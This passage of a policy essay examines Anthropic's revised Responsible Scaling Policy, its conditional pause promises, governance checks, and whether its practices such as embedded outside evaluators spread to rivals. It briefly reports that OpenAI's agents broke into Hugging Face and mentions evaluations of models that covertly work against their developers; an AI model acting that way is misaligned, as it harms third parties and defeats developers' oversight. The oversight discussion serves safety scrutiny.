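All these reasons are serious, and several apply to any company that makes such a promise. Anthropic's founders could have foreseen them all in 2023, when rivals were already racing and nobody could protect a model from the best-equipped spies. Anthropic feared that it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, but by its own account this had not yet happened when it dropped the promise.

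### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the new policy contains promises that depend on competitors. It covers three situations, and in April Anthropic added a general assurance for other cases.

| State of the race | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
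| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy for a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Any other situation, such as a close race with one careless competitor | To "strongly consider" pausing |

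The promise for a clear lead turns the lead argument into a rule. Suppose Anthropic needs three months for safety work, its nearest rival is six months behind, and it counts anything over two months as a significant lead. It does the work and is still three months ahead. If the work takes nine months instead, Anthropic delays for four, until its lead has shrunk to two months, and may then go ahead with five months of work undone. If its lead was only one month at the start, it doesn't have to delay.

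Anthropic is therefore promising to spend a lead if it has one, which is weaker than promising to be safe. That may be all a company can sensibly promise when a careless rival is close behind, but the promise matters only if large leads occur. Amodei himself wrote in November 2026 that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

In a close race, a single competitor can release Anthropic from the duty to match good safety practice, because under its policy that duty applies only when there is strong evidence about every competitor. If four rivals can make a strong case for their systems and a fifth can't, the policy requires Anthropic only to consider pausing.

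Apart from these conditions, Anthropic has replaced some of its old requirements with goals that it publishes and grades but does not treat as binding. It has met at least one early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters, almost three months before the target date. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the outside hackers Anthropic pays to find them. The work was useful, but it didn't require Anthropic to slow down.

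### Who decides that Anthropic is ahead

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and on the development plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means.

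The board and the trust have more power when Anthropic's reason for going ahead is largely that other companies would create much of the danger anyway. In that case, both must approve the assessment. This is the strongest internal check in the policy, because a company in a race will most want to use that excuse.

Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a highly capable model, and this standard favours going ahead. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and is 95 per cent sure about each one. If those judgements are independent, it is only 81 per cent sure about all four, which may not count as clear evidence. Companies also hide their best models, so a leader will often be unsure that it leads. Anthropic could have promised instead to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close, but it would then sometimes have delayed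 for nothing and lost its lead to a rival whose progress it couldn't see.

A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic defined this as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It has since revised the definition twice. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further.

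Doubling here means two normal years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling would require making it about 81 times as effective. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, so a steady pace would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

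The definition leaves out other dangers, including hacking. This clause would not require Anthropic to slow down over a model like Mythos Preview, no matter how large its lead, unless the model also sped up AI research enough to meet the definition.

### The threshold and the six-week delay

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic came close to the situation the clause describes. On 10 November it told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single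 model and the prospectus is about the company's direction.

Even people with inside access could not settle whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, just short of 2, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

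Outsiders can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a fair reason in a race, but the redactions also keep the public from verifying whether a promise made to it has been triggered.

Anthropic has not publicly invoked the clause, and it probably did not have to. It expected a highly capable model, but OpenAI was reporting rapid automation of its own research, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would follow soon.

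On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had nonetheless put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones.

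This delay used up time in the laboratory, unlike the hold on Mythos Preview. If the nearest rival was three months behind, Anthropic gave up about half its lead. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had also postponed some launches until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. He said the delay might last longer than six weeks if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

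But Anthropic set the length of the delay, will judge the results and can start training when it likes. CyberScoop's reporter took the essay to suggest that the company would not stand still while competitors passed it. The episode is evidence that Anthropic's managers will spend part of a short lead when no rule requires it, but it doesn't show that they would spend all of one.

Amodei made a larger promise in the same essay, in brackets. He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends entirely on what the people running the company believe. It makes no exception for what rivals do, although Anthropic's official policy rules out committing to its strictest standards unilaterally.

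### Exceptions in rivals' policies

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to stay more protective than the other developer even then. These conditions are stricter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than its rival.

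Google DeepMind also wrote in its framework that one company's security measures are worth much less to society if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the highest level of risk only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed might not count.

Although each exception is reasonable alone, together they let one reckless company loosen the rules for all the others, and the small increases in risk add up. If five companies each relax their safeguards enough to raise the yearly risk of disaster by half a percentage point, each may say that its own change was not meaningful, but the total risk has risen by about 2.5 points.

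### Did Anthropic break its word?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, denied that the company had ever bound itself. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. He conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund note that he also called the move away from an implied one-sided pause the biggest change in the new version.

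Some readers thought it had been fairly plain that safety commitments could require a company to pause alone. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier text about such commitments, which included a promise to delay development "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader admitted that this did not explicitly mean pausing alone, but found it odd to read it as a promise to delay only if others did too. Journalists had also taken the promise at face value. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a trigger that would stop training unless the company could be certain that its AI would be safe.

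In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 a matter of trust*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had broken its promises and whether it had benefited from people acting on them. Amodei's account suggests that it could have benefited. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and a promise to stop when development became dangerous would have attracted just the people who worried about that danger. Rivals may have relied on the promise too, since several modelled their own policies on Anthropic's.

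Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception later, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the last option. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, but they criticised the company for failing to correct the impression that the promise was binding. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more open.

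Karnofsky is right about the wording, and Anthropic deserves credit for changing the policy in public before a crisis forced it to. But the critics are right about what the change means for the lead argument. For more than two years, Anthropic's commitment to stop was the best evidence that a frontier developer would one day slow down, and it lasted only until Anthropic expected that keeping it would require a real sacrifice.

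Amodei prefers to point to what Anthropic has done. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October he cited holding Mythos back for four months, a count that must include the weeks before Anthropic announced the model. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced into a decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

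### What could hold a company to its word

A board can dismiss a chief executive who breaks a promise, but the dismissal may not last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had a legal duty to a charitable mission, and most of them had no shares in the company. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The dispute was not over a pause to spend a lead on safety, but a board that ordered one would need the same employees to stay.

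OpenAI has since strengthened the board's position on paper. When it restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety. A safety committee can halt a release, but there is no publicly known case of it overruling the company's managers.

Anthropic's trust has a different weakness. The company set it up to choose a majority of the board, but disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the trustees can order an outside review and must approve the reviewers. The board must consult them before changing the policy but does not need their approval.

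Employees can enforce a promise if they know about a breach and are free to speak. In June 2024 Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had asked some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and to keep those agreements secret. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, acknowledged the practice and released people from the secrecy. Anthropic's policy now bars terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Until July 2026, however, all staff with normal clearance could read the company's full risk assessments. Since then, it has had to show them to only 200 employees, and everyone else gets a version with some redactions.

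A contract could give a developer a financial reason to keep a promise. OpenAI and Microsoft originally agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI's board declared that the company had built AGI. Billions of dollars depended on that declaration, and in 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify it. No developer has accepted an outside panel's ruling on when it must pause.

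The penalties would also have to be very large. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $10 billion and a panel would detect a breach half the time. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion for breaking the promise to cost more, on average, than keeping it. Rivals are the obvious parties to such a contract, but competition law is an obstacle.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and in a listed company, owning $2 million worth of shares is enough. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly increased the number of people who could sue. But judges give directors wide latitude, and most investors would rather the company went faster.

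Securities law had a more immediate effect. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page. Investors can hold the company liable for misleading statements in the prospectus, but they cannot make it stop when it reaches the threshold.

A government can require a stop, as the export-control order on Fable 5 showed, but the state laws that Amodei supported are mostly about disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which would cost the developer sales but not stop it from training. Amodei now wants federal rules. According to CyberScoop, he would rather block training and release until safeguards are ready than cap the computing power companies use for AI research, because a block rewards companies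 for building safeguards sooner. He suggests that Congress let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. Such a law would take the decision away from the company that stands to lose by stopping, and it would also bind that company's rivals. Anthropic gave up its own promise mainly because its rivals were free to continue.

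## Whether a careful leader raises rivals' safety standards

A careful company could make AI safer without ever using up its lead if its rivals copied its precautions. Dario Amodei calls this the race to the top, which he distinguishes from hurrying to build safe AI before others build the dangerous kind. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

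He admits that being in the lead lets a company do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but also speeds up the field. In a footnote, he adds that a company can start a race to the top without being first, though with less effect. A defender of the lead argument therefore has to show both that rivals copied Anthropic and that they would have copied it less if it had stayed slightly behind.

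### What would count as evidence

If rivals copied a practice, it should have begun at one company and spread to the others soon afterwards, and no law, scandal or other shared cause should explain the timing. Dates alone prove little, because the other companies might have adopted the practice anyway. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that one company influenced another, and that with this influence the second had a 90 per cent chance of adopting the practice within eight months. If it had a 60 per cent chance without the influence, seeing it adopt the practice in that time should raise your estimate only to 60 per cent. If it had only a 10 per cent chance without the influence, your estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

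The content matters as well, because a rival can copy the name of a practice and leave out the part that costs money.

### Safety policies, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Five weeks later OpenAI announced that it was writing a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it published in December. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

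The order of events fits the claim, but the companies also faced the same political pressure. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models before release. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the first AI safety summit, which began on 1 November. OpenAI made its announcement in the week before the summit. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* (2026) that similar policies may reflect this kind of pressure, so they don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top.

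Political pressure explains why OpenAI published something that autumn, but not why it chose the same design as Anthropic, in which the company defines levels of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to each. That design came partly from METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been developing it and had advised Anthropic. METR published its own account of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Anthropic's main contribution was to go first and show that a company could adopt such a policy and keep working, which may have brought OpenAI's policy forward by some months.

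Anthropic deserves less direct credit for the policies that came later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. Governments set that deadline, although Anthropic's example helped shape what they asked for.

Safeguards against biological weapons spread in a similar way. Anthropic turned on its filters in May 2025, and OpenAI activated comparable protections for its ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI would probably have added them that summer anyway, because both companies' models were becoming more capable in biology at about the same time and both companies' policies already called for such protections.

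### Research that rivals took up

Sparse autoencoders, a tool for studying what happens inside a model (interpretability), spread among AI companies, and no law or scandal explains why. An artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, and people can recognize what many of these features represent, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Anthropic published results on a very small model in October 2023. Google DeepMind published an improved version of the tool in April 2024, and in June OpenAI reported using sparse autoencoders to find 16 million features in GPT-4.

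But Anthropic was not the only source. A few weeks before its paper, independent researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham had published much the same method, tested on small, freely available models. Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic, had previously done interpretability research at Google and OpenAI. The idea spread through people as well as papers, and it would probably have reached the other companies in some form anyway.

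It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders improved safety. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the tool did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team moved away from it.

Anthropic has also benefited from safety research done at OpenAI. Its founders brought reinforcement learning from human feedback from OpenAI, which also did much of the early work on reading models' written reasoning for signs of bad plans. In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic thought such tests worked better when organisations compared notes, because no one team could think of every useful scenario. In Anthropic's own tests, OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Claude. This looks more like researchers learning from one another than a leader raising its rivals' standards.

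### Letting evaluators inside

The strongest evidence for the race to the top comes from autumn 2026. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Altman responded the same day by pledging that OpenAI would do so too. Altman was answering Anthropic, so the evidence of influence doesn't rest on timing alone.

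Still, other things had prepared both men for the idea. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the pledges. Outsiders had also been asking for deeper access for years. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development.

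Some outside evaluators had access to unreleased models before Anthropic's pledge. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and METR (then called ARC Evals) tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR arranged with four rivals half a year before the pledge. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

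Anthropic announced on 15 October that the METR team had started work, citing both its own pledge and the White House accord of 29 September (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

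OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company) as assessors.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
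| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture bad behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |

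OpenAI's version is narrower than what Altman had promised. Its assessors get only the access each agreed project needs, while METR's team at Anthropic has something closer to an employee's access. Apollo's staff can publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as essential.

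Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. OpenAI had publicly followed Anthropic that day, but two months later it was measuring itself against a weaker standard that every signatory of the accord had accepted. The pilot may still be a step towards fuller access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the six weeks an "initial exercise".

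Anthropic's own openness has limits. It redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment, though METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Three days before Amodei's pledge, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's testing institute. A rival could copy either Anthropic's openness or its decision not to submit the model.

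Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. No company has yet said publicly that it changed its plans because an embedded evaluator told it to.

### When standards fall

Companies can copy one another's exceptions too. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened the exception in its own safety policy, OpenAI added one that applies when rivals are careless. The evidence that Anthropic influenced this change is about as good as the evidence that it influenced OpenAI's first safety policy in 2023. Anyone who credits Anthropic with that first policy because of the dates should also be ready to blame it for the exception. In both cases, the two companies could plausibly have been responding to the same pressure, which in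 2025 was competition from a growing number of strong rivals.

Other standards slipped without anyone setting an example. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety testing about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 without one, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which published a report in August. Embarrassment in front of other researchers may have helped, and it would have worked just as well if the critics had worked for a company in third place.

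Williams and Freund feared that rivals would weaken their policies too once Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. At least one important rival, OpenAI, did not abandon its policy. Six months later, it paused work on Astra under its Preparedness Framework.

The Pentagon dispute was a harder test because refusing was expensive. OpenAI signed its own agreement the day after Anthropic refused. If a careful leader's example influenced rivals as strongly as Amodei believes, OpenAI should at least have hesitated longer.

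### What the companies told legislators

A law can raise every company's standards at once, so a careful company's lobbying may matter more than its own safety practices. The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have let the state sue a developer before any harm occurred.

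Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July that it would support the bill if he amended it to remove a proposed state agency and to stop the state from suing over inadequate precautions unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that AI safety was so young that working out best practice still took original research. It said that its own policy had turned out to be full of ambiguities when first applied to a product, and that officials without experience of frontier models might require the wrong things.

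Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic requested. By one critic's count, they fully met five requests, partly met three and rejected one. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Anthropic did not formally endorse it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute accused the company of a "cynical procedural move", because some of its amendments would have sent the bill through more committees, any of which could have killed it.

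OpenAI opposed the bill outright, writing in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive people out of California, and that Congress should deal with dangers of this kind. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, and that leaving the state would not help a company because the bill applied to anyone doing business there. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, after Google, Meta and many investors had also objected.

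Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. An earlier draft had also required outside audits, but legislators removed them. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to treat companies as compliant if they already met federal or European commitments.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that its fines were "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores replied that the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing, and that Clark's wording repeated a falsehood lobbyists were spreading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after weakening it to resemble California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the signed version.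 Amodei now lists it among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, but that is fair only for the weaker version.

OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Congress for tougher rules in 2023. Altman proposed an agency that would license powerful models, and Amodei proposed mandatory testing during training and before release. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and OpenAI had already asked the White House to shield companies that cooperated with the federal government from state laws. Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, but by then he wanted federal law to require only transparency.

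His explanation, that it was too early to write stricter laws well, is hard to reconcile with his own testimony of July 2023, when he thought Congress could require tests. Critics think the companies favor regulation in general but oppose each particular bill. That is a reasonable description of OpenAI's record, and of Anthropic's in 2024. It has fit Anthropic less well since the company endorsed SB 53 and, in 2026, asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's models. Political donations differ in the same way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign group that set out to defeat Bores, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

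Anthropic did not raise OpenAI's position on regulation to match its own. Anthropic's clearest effect on the law came through its safety policy. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and European rules. That origin also weakens these laws, because a developer largely writes the plan that the law then requires it to follow. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so changing its Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically change those duties.

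### Could an outsider have done it?

Organisations that build no frontier models started or shaped many of these practices. METR helped design the safety policies and gained access to four companies before any of them had pledged to admit evaluators. Cunningham's group published its work on sparse autoencoders without a large model. Governments set the Seoul deadline, and independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

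An outsider does need at least one willing company. METR's staff used to say that companies' reluctance to share information limited their work more than a shortage of staff did. A developer that agrees first shows that the practice is feasible and gives engineers somewhere else to work if their employer refuses. Altman's pledge in September 2026 is hard to imagine without Amodei's, and no nonprofit could have put him under the same pressure that afternoon.

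A company willing to adopt safety practices can influence its rivals without being in the lead. When Anthropic published its scaling policy and its first work on sparse autoencoders in the autumn of 2023, its best model was clearly weaker than GPT-4, but OpenAI and Google still took up both ideas. Access for evaluators was the only practice that spread from Anthropic while it was at or near the front.
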